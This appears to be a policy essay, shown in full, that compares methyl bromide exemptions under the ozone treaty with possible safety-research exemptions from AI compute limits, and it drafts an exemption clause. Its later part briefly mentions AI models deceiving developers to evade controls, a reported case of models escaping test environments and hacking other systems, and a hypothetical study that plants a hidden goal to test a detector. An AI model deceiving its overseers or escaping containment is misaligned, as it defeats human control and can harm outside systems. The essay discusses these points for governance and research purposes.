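Other countries, including Australia, have lowered or plan to lower their workplace limits for methyl bromide. In Long Beach, California, an air monitor near a school recorded an average of 2.1 parts per billion, twice the safety threshold. Tighter limits push fumigators to capture the gas or stop using it. But they could slow the move away from methyl bromide, because regulators are also proposing tighter limits for phosphine, the substitute New Zealand now relies on.

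### Heat instead of gas

China almost stopped using methyl bromide on wood packaging, an exempt use, by switching to heat treatment, which importing countries already accepted. The treatment must heat the wood to 56 °C throughout. Between 2012 and 2014, Chinese companies used 897.8 tonnes of methyl bromide on pallets and crates, about 300 tonnes a year. In 2023 they used 2 tonnes. Heat treatment replaced almost all of the methyl bromide they no longer used.

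The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel got those figures from a personal communication, not a published dataset, and atmospheric measurements have raised doubts about China's methyl bromide figures in general. Still, the direction is believable, because exporters could switch to heat without negotiating with any foreign government.

Used cars can also be treated with either gas or heat. New Zealand wants imported cars free of the brown marmorated stink bug, an Asian insect that attacks many crops. Exporters in Yokohama heat the cars in insulated sheds, holding them at 60 °C for 10 minutes. Each batch takes 40 minutes, including warming, cooling and handling. Members of the Methyl Bromide Committee watched this in March 2026 and considered it practical and affordable. Fumigators in Kenya still use methyl bromide against the same insect.

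### Changing the rule that requires the treatment

Japan reduced its methyl bromide use partly by deciding that fewer pests needed quarantine treatment. For twenty years its officials have regularly reviewed the list of quarantine pests and removed some from it. Once a pest is off the list, an inspector who finds it in a shipment of fruit no longer has to order quarantine fumigation. The panel credits this with reducing use but gives no tonnage. Use also fell because Japan now imports fewer logs and more sawn timber and plywood, which need no treatment.

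An importing country can also drop its fumigation requirement for a single product. Bangladesh used to require fumigation of American cotton against the boll weevil. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the cotton industry gave it data and field demonstrations to show that baled cotton carried no risk, and Bangladesh agreed to accept a plant-health certificate with a declaration instead. The USDA called the change, which affects a market worth more than $475 million a year, "the result of decades of hard work".

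Fumigating Chilean grapes is a bigger use, among the largest that American plant-health officials monitor. In July 2024 the United States stopped requiring methyl bromide for these grapes and allowed irradiation or a "systems approach" instead. A systems approach combines several weaker measures, such as vineyard inspections, trapping and packing-house checks, that together give enough protection. American grape growers, who compete with Chilean imports, challenged the change in court. The old fumigation rule had protected them from competition as well as from insects.

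Once an importing government wants to move away from methyl bromide, researchers can often offer an alternative. For Chilean grapes, a mixture of ethyl formate and carbon dioxide applied after cold storage controls both the European grapevine moth and the Chilean false red mite. The United States registered ethyl formate for grapes, citrus and kiwifruit in August 2025.

Some exporters still have no workable substitute for methyl bromide. American growers of apples and sweet cherries need a treatment that kills pests within about three hours, leaves the fruit undamaged and can handle large volumes. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) lists cost, lack of registration and importing countries' requirements as further obstacles to switching.

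### A substitute that waits for permission

Ethanedinitrile (EDN) looks like the most promising gas for treating logs. In one laboratory study that NAPPO cites, it killed every test insect 15 centimetres deep in timber. Methyl bromide killed them all only down to 5 centimetres, and killed fewer than one in ten at 15 centimetres. EDN also works in colder weather, does not deplete ozone and is not a greenhouse gas. But it damages fresh produce, so it cannot replace methyl bromide for fruit.

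Australia registered EDN in 2013, South Korea in 2019 and New Zealand in 2022. New Zealand took six years to decide, and allowed EDN only on logs and timber for export. By 2025 nobody there had used it commercially, partly because of public concern and tighter environmental law. EDN therefore played no part in New Zealand's big reduction, which came from bark removal, phosphine and other methods that were already available.

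A new treatment has to satisfy pesticide regulators in the country where fumigators apply it and plant-health officials in the country that imports the goods. In its document, NAPPO complains that regulators keep asking for more data on new gases, while methyl bromide, phosphine and sulfuryl fluoride remain approved based on old studies that might not pass today. The complaint seems fair, because careful scrutiny of new treatments keeps the worse gas in use unless regulators also re-examine the old ones.

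### Attempts to limit the exemption by treaty

National action has made up for the parties' failure to agree on joint measures. In Nairobi in October 2023, the parties negotiated over a decision on quarantine and pre-shipment uses for which alternatives exist. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) records that they could not agree on it, even though it was much narrower than a cap on the whole exemption. They agreed on almost everything else on a very heavy agenda.

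A few unwilling governments can block such a proposal, because the parties work by consensus. In July 2026, the parties avoided a vote on a dispute over committee membership, which would have been the first vote in the protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The plant-health agencies of Canada, Mexico and the United States wrote in their 2025 document that the exemption was "unlikely to change anytime soon".

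Governments have also tried to restrict methyl bromide through another treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, which lets countries decide in advance whether to accept imports of listed hazardous chemicals. Its expert committee recommended listing the gas, but some countries objected in May 2025, and the members postponed the decision until their next meeting. A listing would probably make the gas harder to buy in countries that refused imports, but it would not ban quarantine use.

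In May 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel suggested that governments consider limiting the exemption for pre-shipment and "focusing solely on quarantine". Its reasons were that pre-shipment uses have good alternatives and that many governments have trouble telling the two categories apart.

The panel said such measures could reduce emissions by about as much as ending critical uses did. That seems too optimistic if only pre-shipment use ends. In the panel's breakdown for 2007, pre-shipment made up 16 percent of reported exempt consumption, or 20 percent of the consumption it could match to a purpose. If the shares are still similar, ending pre-shipment use would cut about 1,300 to 1,600 tonnes of the 8,000 consumed in 2024. To achieve the reduction the panel described, governments would also have to prevent most emissions from quarantine fumigation, for instance by requiring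 recapture.

Some of the saving could also be lost through reclassification. If pre-shipment uses counted towards a limit and quarantine uses did not, an importing government could keep a treatment exempt by listing the pest as a quarantine pest. The treaty's definition would still apply, but each government interprets it for itself. A limit on pre-shipment would need some outside check on new quarantine listings to be worth much.

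### The end of American production

The next reduction may come from a company's decision. The only American producer of methyl bromide has said it will not renew its licence and will stop production at the end of 2026. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reported this in May 2026, citing a conference paper from October 2025.

American fumigators could import the gas instead. China, India, Israel and Japan still make it, and the treaty does not stop them from supplying quarantine users. The United States consumes about 1,600 tonnes a year, so replacing its own production would take a large share of what those four countries make for exempt uses. Buyers have had more than a year's notice, which makes an outright shortage less likely than a higher price. In New Zealand, a higher price made bark removal worthwhile. American log exporters could do the same if their customers accept debarked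 logs, but cherry growers have no comparable option.

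## Why one exemption closed and the other lasted

The critical-use exemption ended and the quarantine and pre-shipment exemption lasted, although governments argued far more about critical uses. The most likely explanation combines two differences between growers and the fumigators who treat cargo. Growers had to defend a shrinking allowance every year, while fumigators had no allowance to defend. Growers could also usually change their methods without asking anyone abroad, while fumigators often needed a foreign government's consent. It is hard to say how much each difference mattered, because there are only two exemptions and they cover different uses.

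### Six differences

| | Critical uses | Quarantine and pre-shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | All the parties together, after expert review | Each government, by its own reading of the definitions |
| Must anyone show the need again? | Yes, in every round | No |
| Is there a quantity? | A tonnage for each country and use | None |
| Does it expire? | After the year it covers | No |
| Who is named in public? | The country and the use, and in the United States the group of growers | The country |
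| Can the user switch alone? | Usually, once national regulators approve a substitute | Often not, because the importing government must accept it |

The decisions on critical uses were very detailed. In one, the Ozone Secretariat lists 0.914 tonnes for research on American eggplants in 2006. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names California's rose nurseries and an association of fruit-tree nurseries, and gives the pest, soil or legal problem that qualified each for the gas. For quarantine uses, EPA requires reports and records from distributors and fumigators, but the treaty bodies publish only a total for each country.

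The first five rows of the table describe rules that the parties wrote, and the last describes the work itself. All six differ between the two exemptions, so the table alone can't show which differences mattered.

There are two exceptions to the last row. The nursery on Prince Edward Island could not switch to the cheap substitute because its province forbade it, and it was the last critical user. Chinese companies that fumigated pallets could switch to heat at any time because importing countries already accepted it, and they almost stopped using methyl bromide even though no treaty limited their use. In both cases, the user's freedom to switch predicts the outcome better than the exemption does.

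### Did yearly renewal force growers to switch?

The argument for the design of the critical-use exemption is that its falling tonnage gave growers a reason to try alternatives. They expected large losses without methyl bromide, so few had a reason to try anything else while the gas was plentiful. *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) found that as the allocations shrank, California's strawberry growers increased their yields, acreage, exports, revenues and market share. They did so through a recession and against competitors in Mexico who could still use the gas. If growers had overestimated the cost of switching this badly, they would probably have waited much longer to switch had the allocations not shrunk.

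The growers also had alternatives. In *Going both ways*, Guthman (2016) tracked fumigant use in California, interviewed growers and found that many had replaced methyl bromide with other fumigants. The switch was no great gain for people living near the fields, but it didn't require agreement from a trading partner.

The main objection is that growers under the same yearly review moved at very different speeds. These are the amounts that the United States nominated for strawberry fields, from Wolverton:

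| Growers in | For 2006 (tonnes) | For 2010 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,087 | 953 | −12% |
| Florida | 296 | 163 | −45% |
| Other eastern states | 230 | 76 | −67% |

California restricted the main substitute, and some growers there went back to methyl bromide every third year because of new soil diseases. Renewal seems to have worked quickly only where a usable substitute existed.

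County records show the same pattern. California Health Report's *Banned Pesticide Use Remains High in CA Strawberry Fields* (2011) found that use in Monterey County, the state's main strawberry area, fell only 24 percent between 1999 and 2009, from about 1.7 million pounds to 1.3 million. In San Luis Obispo County, it rose from 110,000 pounds to 125,000. Growers in and around Monterey County planted more strawberries later in that period, so use per acre probably fell faster than the county total. Still, four or five rounds of review had not come close to ending use in Monterey County.

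It is also possible that the yearly review mostly recorded progress that was happening anyway, since researchers were improving the substitutes throughout. The review probably contributed to that progress, because the parties and national officials repeatedly granted less than growers had asked for. But nobody can observe what the same growers would have done with a ten-year exemption.

### Are quarantine treatments harder to replace?

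Methyl bromide is often harder to replace in quarantine than in farming. A grower can accept a slightly worse harvest, but a quarantine treatment has to kill almost every insect, often of several species, and both trading governments have to agree on it. In 2009, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel could find no effective substitute for some uses, including treating grain against khapra beetle and some fruit against codling moth. Exporters often cannot choose the treatment. According to NAPPO, more than 95 percent of the methyl bromide that Canada has used since 2019 went on quarantine and pre-shipment treatments for export logs, on behalf of the importing countries.

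But the same 2009 report weakens this explanation. It estimated that perhaps 80 percent of quarantine and pre-shipment use was technically replaceable, and found that the rules named methyl bromide as the only treatment for a relatively small share of the volume. NRDC later cited a lower figure from the treaty's advisers, 40 percent of quarantine uses. The two estimates may measure different things, since the higher one assumes regulators would approve substitutes they had not yet accepted. Even by the lower estimate, fumigators could have replaced a lot of methyl bromide.

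The exemption is also partly responsible for the difficulty. The panel listed the low price and plentiful supply of exempt gas among the obstacles to new treatments, and noted that officials often had little incentive to change a rule that favoured methyl bromide. Few exporters will pay for trials to prove that a substitute kills 99.99 percent of a beetle's larvae while methyl bromide is cheap, legal and unlimited. Some of the demand that seems hard to reduce in the 2020s may therefore result from the wording chosen in 1992.

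### The same work under different rules

Comparing countries helps a little to separate the effect of the rules from the difficulty of replacing methyl bromide. The closest comparison is soil fumigation in plant nurseries. According to UNEP's 2026 report, American nurseries can still fumigate with methyl bromide under the quarantine exemption, while every other party phased out this use through the critical-use process. Nurseries everywhere have broadly similar substitutes, including soilless growing, which suggests that the rules made a difference.

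The comparison is imperfect, though. American nurseries used both routes for a time. The United States' *Methyl Bromide Critical Use Renomination for Preplant Soil Use* (2007) requested critical-use methyl bromide for strawberry nursery stock for 2009, presumably for plants that no quarantine rule covered. American quarantine use also appears to have fallen since 2009 despite having no limit, although nobody has accurate figures. Strawberry nurseries in Australia and Canada were among the last critical users to stop, so even where yearly review applied, it took well over a decade to end this use.

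Every party had the same unlimited exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment uses of methyl bromide, but the results ranged from a ban in the European Union to rapid growth in India. Russia also ended quarantine use, through a law that stopped other uses at the same time. These differences came from national law, trading partners and the goods each country ships, rather than from the treaty's wording. European exporters managed without methyl bromide after the ban, though many switched to a fumigant that warms the climate.

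Pre-shipment treatment is a further test because it has the weak rules of the quarantine exemption but not the difficult pests. If difficulty were the whole explanation, pre-shipment use should have faded early. Yet it still made up 14 percent of the estimated use in 2007, or about 1,200 tonnes, according to the summary of the panel's 2009 report, although several substitutes for grain already existed or were close to market. Similarly, the international standard for wood packaging accepted heat treatment from 2002, but Chinese companies were still fumigating packaging with methyl bromide a decade later. Replaceable uses can evidently last for years when nothing pushes users to replace them, and they can end without a treaty limit, as this one nearly did.

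These cases suggest that the lack of a limit prolonged the easier quarantine and pre-shipment uses, while the hardest ones would probably have needed an exemption under any rules. But two exemptions that cover different work, plus a handful of countries that chose their own policies, are too little evidence to measure how much of the outcome was due to the exemptions' design.

### Growers, producers and the politics of delay

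Most scholarship on methyl bromide was written while the American exemptions were still large, and it blames organised interests for them. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, argues that CFC makers accepted a ban once they had profitable substitutes to sell, whereas methyl bromide makers had none. Methyl bromide makers sat on the Methyl Bromide Committee from the start and fought to have its 1994 report conclude that there were no alternatives. American growers feared losing sales to competitors in countries such as China. Gareau had described the American position as protectionism in an earlier paper, based on attending treaty meetings from 2003 to 2006.

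Gareau and DuPuis (2009) argued in *From Public to Private Global Environmental Governance* that the phase-out had "stalled" because governments had come to value private knowledge about economic damage over public knowledge about protecting citizens and nature. They saw the case as support for the view that neoliberal forms of governance cannot solve global environmental problems.

This work explains the delay well. American growers kept their exemption for twelve seasons after the ban began, and the size of their early requests is hard to explain without their political influence. But "stalled" was too strong a word even in 2009, because the parties had already cut the American allowance to less than half its 2005 level. The exemption later closed under the same treaty and the same test of market disruption, without a new system of government.

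As an explanation of which exemption survived, lobbying gets the order wrong. The growers had the louder and better organised campaign, and they lost their exemption. (Neither paper was written to answer this question. Gareau compares methyl bromide with CFCs, and Gareau and DuPuis compare the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.)

The argument could still hold if a use that nobody attacks needs no defence. Exporters and fumigators did speak up when EPA asked how broadly to read the quarantine exemption, which gives this idea some support. But if loud lobbying and silence both count as signs of power, the theory fits any result. A fair test would need a serious attempt to cap quarantine use. The closest attempt, the failed negotiation of 2023, covered only uses with alternatives, and governments may have had honest doubts about those alternatives.

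Gareau's point about profit may be more useful. Dow sold competing soil fumigants and pressed EPA to tighten the critical-use system. Fewer companies promoted quarantine substitutes, and the 2009 task force named the lack of patent protection for some of them as an obstacle. A company would earn little, for example, by persuading a government to accept bark removal as a substitute. But commercial backing cannot have been essential, because the exemptions kept shrinking after the maker of iodomethane, once a promising soil fumigant, withdrew it from the American market in 2012.

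### Sympathy for keeping out pests

Few governments want to be seen supporting a policy that could let in more foreign pests. When Kenya proposed a decision on excess supplies of methyl bromide reaching developing countries, it took care to explain that it did not mean to affect quarantine uses, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Sympathy doesn't explain well why the pre-shipment exemption lasted, however. Pre-shipment treatments mostly kill insects that both countries already have. They may have stayed exempt because the exemption covered them in the same sentence as quarantine. Growers, whose exemption closed, also had sympathy. Vegetable Growers News' *Phase-Out Continues; Critical Use Exemptions Continue* (2007) reported that growers kept receiving exemptions because nobody had intended "to cripple producers". The governments that banned quarantine use of the gas cared about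 pests as much as others did, but chose to control them in other ways.

A lack of data may have done more than sympathy to keep the exemption for shipments open. At the end of 2004, Scoop's *Parties Move To Protect World's Vital Ozone Layer* reported that the parties knew well how much methyl bromide farmers put on soil but not how much was used on shipments of rice, maize and goods on pallets. The parties ordered a survey, which the article described as a possible first step towards controlling those uses. Without reliable figures for each use, a government that wanted a limit would have struggled to propose one.

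### Could the parties have agreed on a stricter text?

Defenders of the exemptions can argue that there would have been no early ban without them. The evidence for this is fairly good in the case of critical uses. Gareau describes the 1995 exemption for farming as a response to opposition from American agriculture, and says the European Community accepted the exemption with extreme reluctance. By NRDC's account, the United States led the 1997 agreement that paired the 2005 end date with an exemption for critical uses. The American delegate Claudia McMurray warned the 2003 meeting that refusing her country's request "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international action. Negotiators have an incentive to give such warnings, but the bills and threats in Congress suggest that hers wasn't only a tactic.

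By a rough calculation, the earlier phase-out date in the 1997 bargain cut what the United States was allowed from 2005 to 2009 by about half, even with exemptions that critics thought outrageous. Under the schedule agreed in 1995, developed countries could have kept consuming half their baseline from 2005 until the ban in 2010. For the United States, that is about 12,750 tonnes a year, or 63,750 tonnes over five years. Under the 1997 schedule, the parties authorised about 33,800 tonnes of American critical uses in the same five years, and part of that came from old stocks.

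The comparison somewhat overstates the bargain's benefit, because American growers might not have used their full allowance under the older schedule. It also does not show whether the United States would have accepted the 2005 date with a tighter exemption, such as one that had to shrink every year. American requests did shrink every year, so a rule requiring this might have been little burden to the government. But growers did not know that in 1997, and their fears would have led them to fight the rule.

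For quarantine, the defence explains why there was an exemption better than why it had no limit. In 1992 some countries earned much of their income from goods that importers required them to fumigate, and a ban could have shut them out of those markets. It would still have been hard to get governments to accept a cap at the 1992 level of use. If quarantine and pre-shipment took about a tenth of world consumption, the cap would have been around 6,000 tonnes, and reported use has been above that ever since. Developing countries also expected their use to grow. They would have given up much less by agreeing to a date for reviewing the exemption. The record of the 1992 debates shows no government that would have walked away over a review date, though nobody seems to have tested the idea.

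### Inhalers, halons and feedstock

Other ozone-depleting chemicals offer a loose comparison. Governments had to request and justify an exemption for asthma inhalers that used CFCs, as they did for growers. That exemption ended after manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Chemical feedstock, like quarantine use, is excluded from the count by definition, and it amounted to about 1.95 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 2024. Both cases fit the idea that exemptions tend to close when they must be renewed and to last when the use is not counted, but the uses differ here as well. Factories turn nearly all of the feedstock into other substances, so the parties had much less reason to end its use.

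Halons, the gases in aircraft fire extinguishers, have stayed in use in a third way, through recovery from old equipment. In its 2026 report, UNEP expects the supply of the main halon to run out around 2035, give or take four years. If airlines then need new production, governments would have to request an essential-use exemption. UNEP suggests that the parties may need to change that procedure, because no single country can work out how much halon its civil aviation will need in a given year. Yearly requests for methyl bromide for quarantine would have met a similar problem, because an exporting country's needs depend on what importing countries' inspectors require.

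## Research and safety exemptions in AI compute limits

Governments approved some difficult uses of methyl bromide year by year and did not count others toward the limits. Both methods already appear in AI law and proposals. The European Union's AI Act exempts most research from its rules, while a draft treaty on superintelligence would have officials approve safety work case by case.

### Triggers and ceilings

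Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. A law can use a FLOP figure as a trigger, which imposes duties such as publishing a safety plan on developers who pass it, or as a ceiling, which forbids larger training runs. An exemption from a ceiling needs much more justification because it lets someone build a model that nobody else may build, while an exemption from a trigger mostly saves paperwork.

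The AI Act uses a compute threshold to trigger duties for developers, not to limit how much compute they use. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) poses a systemic risk, and it gives the model's developer extra duties. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would also impose duties without limiting compute, starting at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. Developers above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model they deploy and tell the government about serious incidents. The largest developers would also face audits.

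The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, comes closer to a ceiling. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The draft that followed goes further, with a power to make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models, as quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Compute is an input, so a regulator could use that power to cap it. A third bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Congress has passed none of the three.

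The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². Owners of older models could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the treaty to stop anyone from building an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. The ceiling is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

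OpenAI has proposed limiting ability instead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards required before each step up. A week earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) described limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. (A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces.) Scher and colleagues would also have preferred to limit ability, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

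| Text | Figure | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Extra duties | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Bounds that a regulator could require | The company breaks the law | Discussion draft |
| Superintelligence treaty | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval needed, then a ban | Proposal |
| OpenAI's proposal | A level of ability | No further step without safeguards | Proposal |

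### What the texts exempt

In the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the AI Act, Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release. The definition of a general-purpose model, in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, also leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms the exclusion for research before release and lists another for systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

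The word "sole" keeps the first of these exclusions fairly narrow. A company that trains a model for research and later sells access to it cannot rely on Article 2(6). According to the Act's recitals, an ordinary AI system stays under the law even when a scientist uses it for research. So the exclusion depends on why the developer made the model, whereas the methyl bromide exemptions depended on what the user did with the gas. A developer's original purpose is harder for an inspector to check than what somebody does with a gas or a model.

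The exclusion for work before release applies whatever the work's purpose, and it has no limit on quantity and no end date. For most companies it ends when they release the model, which they have to do to earn money from it. It might not end for a company that keeps its best model in-house and uses it to write code or run experiments. On one reading of the Act, this internal use already counts as putting the model into service, which would bring it under the law, but that reading is open to argument.

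These exclusions do limited damage because the Act's compute figure only triggers obligations. In a law that capped compute, the same wording would let any developer train a model of any size, as long as the developer did not release it.

The treaty's one-paragraph exemption would let its technical body authorise "carveouts" for work such as testing models for safety, building driverless cars or developing medical tools, and for anything else "deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads that body. Under a carve-out, a run above the ceiling could be permitted with the body's oversight, or a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ could be presumed approved. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out.

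This resembles the critical-use exemption in that it requires approval. But the official decides whether the activity is safe, and the paragraph doesn't require the applicant to show a need for it. The paragraph also sets no quantity or end date and doesn't require exemptions to be published. That is probably an oversight, since other parts of the draft are careful about time limits. For example, if the Director-General changes a threshold in an emergency, the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

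Two other provisions would restrict safety researchers even if they were exempt from the compute limits. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and a separate article would restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A team that invented a safer training method would therefore need approval for the method as well as the run. Military data centres would get a different form of inspection but no exemption.

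The July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no research exemption, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in their comparison of the three bills, though summaries can omit such things. FRONTIER does make a small allowance for safety testing. Developers would have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it does so inside "a designed evaluation". This is sensible because testers deliberately try to get models to deceive, and reporting every case would make the real incidents hard to find. But the allowance should not cover evaluations that reach real systems. Jacobs complained in November that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking into other companies' systems.

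FRONTIER also places the burden of renewal on the government, whereas for critical uses of methyl bromide it fell on the user. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer under such an order has less need of a research exemption, because it can wait for the order to lapse.

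### Why safety researchers might need more compute

Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in capable models, in which case nobody can study it in weak ones. Scher and colleagues themselves think the far harder problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) are likely to appear only at advanced levels of ability.

OpenAI's proposal to let companies take the next step only with adequate safeguards shows the difficulty. Somebody has to find out whether the safeguards work on a model at the next level, but no such model exists yet. The companies can extrapolate from weaker models and hope that the trend holds, or they can let a few people build a stronger one early under tight conditions, which is a safety exemption even if the agreement calls it something else.

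An exemption could also help end a limit. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions once alignment research has, among other things, a years-long record of solving problems. If the limit prevented researchers from building that record, they could not meet this condition for lifting it.

A more ambitious argument for exemptions is that capable models could do alignment research themselves, and that a few exempt models might achieve in months what would take people years. Scher and colleagues doubt this. They argue that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build, and that the work would be of little use unless researchers could trust or control the systems that did it. They accept that the plan might work, but think nobody should be confident in it. Having a model do safety research is therefore a weaker reason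 for an exemption than needing to study the model, because it depends on the model already being fairly safe.

The need is also limited, because researchers who examine a model's internal workings, test its behaviour or build monitors for it mostly run existing models, which a ceiling on training does not prevent. By the treaty's own count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Researchers could keep using those published models and retrain them within the 10²³ allowance. They could not control how a large model learns from the start, or study abilities that no existing model has. An exemption should cover those two cases and probably little else.

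### Why the exemption could defeat the limit

A model trained for safety research can also be used commercially. Researchers who want to test whether people can supervise an AI model that is very good at programming have to train one, and a company could sell it the next day. The methods developed in safety research can have commercial uses too. Alignment researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and it became a standard step in producing commercial chatbots. Good safety research may be especially likely to have commercial uses, because a model that reliably follows instructions is worth more.

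The developer also chooses how to label a run, and a company with a safety team can always find a safety study to attach to a large one. American nurseries that classed their soil fumigation as a quarantine use had to cite an official rule at the plants' destination, but the EU's wording on research does not require a developer to cite anything from outside the company.

Countries that distrust each other have a further reason to object, because a rival's exempt run would look much like an attempt to break out of the treaty, and inspectors could confirm its size more easily than its purpose. Giving the United States and China each a veto addresses this objection, but also lets either country block the other's safety research or trade one approval for another.

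Finally, the training itself may be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say the hardest alignment problems arise at advanced levels of ability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, nobody should train the models most worth studying, and a researcher's good intentions don't make those models safer.

The strength of this last objection depends on where the limit is set. If the limit is 10²⁴, an exempt run of 3 × 10²⁴ would produce a model roughly like DeepSeek-V3, which is already public. But an exempt run three times larger than a limit set just below the level that worries people could cause the disaster the limit was meant to prevent. A safety exemption therefore makes most sense when the limit is low, and it needs its own, higher limit.

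### A draft exemption (author's analysis)

The following text is the author's analysis of how the methyl bromide procedure might apply to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. No government or organisation has proposed it, and the figures are illustrative.

1. *Need.* The applicant names a danger, the question that the run would answer and the decision that depends on the answer. It shows, with results from trials below the ceiling, that no existing model, smaller run or other method would do.
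2. *Decision.* A panel whose members have no stake in the applicant or its competitors decides within 60 days and publishes its reasons. If the panel cannot assess a request, it refuses it.
3. *Quantity.* The panel grants a total for the whole project, including failed runs, repeats and later fine-tuning. No model may exceed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and all grants come out of a fixed yearly pool.
4. *Expiry.* A grant ends after 12 months and unused compute lapses. The exemption itself ends after five years unless the legislature or the treaty's parties renew it.
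5. *Permit.* The permit states the data centre, code, data and FLOP. The data centre may not start the run without it, and the holder may not sell it.
6. *Existing models and chips.* The applicant declares the chips it holds and any models above the ceiling, and uses a suitable existing model first. At the end of the project it gives the new model to a secure archive or destroys it.
7. *Classification.* If anyone uses the model, its outputs or its training data in a product or in other training, the run loses its exempt status. The developer must withdraw whatever it built from the run and may not apply again for three years.
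8. *Reporting.* Within 90 days of the end of a project, the panel publishes the compute used, the purpose and the findings. It may withhold details that would help someone build a dangerous model, but never the quantity.
9. *Closure.* Every application gives a date after which the applicant expects to need no exemption. The yearly pool shrinks on a published schedule, and only a new vote can enlarge it.

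Clause 1 requires a decision that the study could affect, which makes the test less vague than "significant market disruption" was. A study that wouldn't change anyone's mind about a safeguard or a limit can wait. Clause 1 still tests only need. That was enough for methyl bromide because a few extra tonnes did a small and predictable amount of harm. But one training run could do more harm than all the other exempt runs combined, so clause 3 limits the size of a single model. The limit of 5 × 10²⁴ is about what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in 2025. A team with better methods could get more out of the same compute, so the panel would need to lower the limit over time.

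The 60-day deadline is also short because AI methods improve quickly. Governments often nominated methyl bromide uses two years or more ahead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a request that was accurate when written would be about nine times too large after two years. But 60 days gives a panel little time to check an applicant's claims, which is why clause 2 treats an unclear case as a refusal.

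A panel without conflicts of interest would be hard to assemble. Many of the people who can judge a frontier training run work for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Retired staff, academics and scientists from government laboratories could fill some seats. If there aren't enough of them, it would be better to let company experts give evidence in public than to let them vote.

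Clause 5 makes the data centre responsible because there are far fewer data centres than researchers. The treaty's inspectors could also rerun part of a declared computation on the same code and data to see whether the result matches, a check that EPA never had for growers' certificates. This could confirm what the operator ran, but not the purpose of the work.

The treaty would control hardware more strictly than the ozone agreement controlled stored methyl bromide. Countries would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The treaty's governing council could also limit yearly chip production to keep countries from stockpiling.

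Models are harder to register because they are only files. Clause 6 relies almost entirely on the developer's promise, so it does little to stop one from secretly keeping a copy. The archive does give honest developers somewhere to store a model other than their own servers.

Clause 7 adapts EPA's remedy for nursery plants that ended up in the wrong market, and it has the same weakness. It works only if somebody connects a later product with an earlier exempt run. It also can't stop staff from taking what they learn on an exempt project, such as a better training method, back to commercial work. The panel could keep them away from that work for a year, but the draft leaves this out because it would deter many good researchers.

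The draft grants no exemption from reporting. A safety lab loses very little by reporting a run, and without its reports a regulator would know least about the largest models. For the same reason, a law that contains only triggers may need no safety exemption, apart from narrow allowances like FRONTIER's for deception inside a test.

### A request under the draft

Suppose a university institute has a tool for detecting hidden goals in AI models and wants to know whether it still works on large ones. The institute asks to do three training runs. It would plant a hidden goal from the start of the first run, train a model without one for comparison in the second, and repeat the first run in the third. Each model would have 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and would learn from 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text).

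A common rule of thumb gives the compute:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

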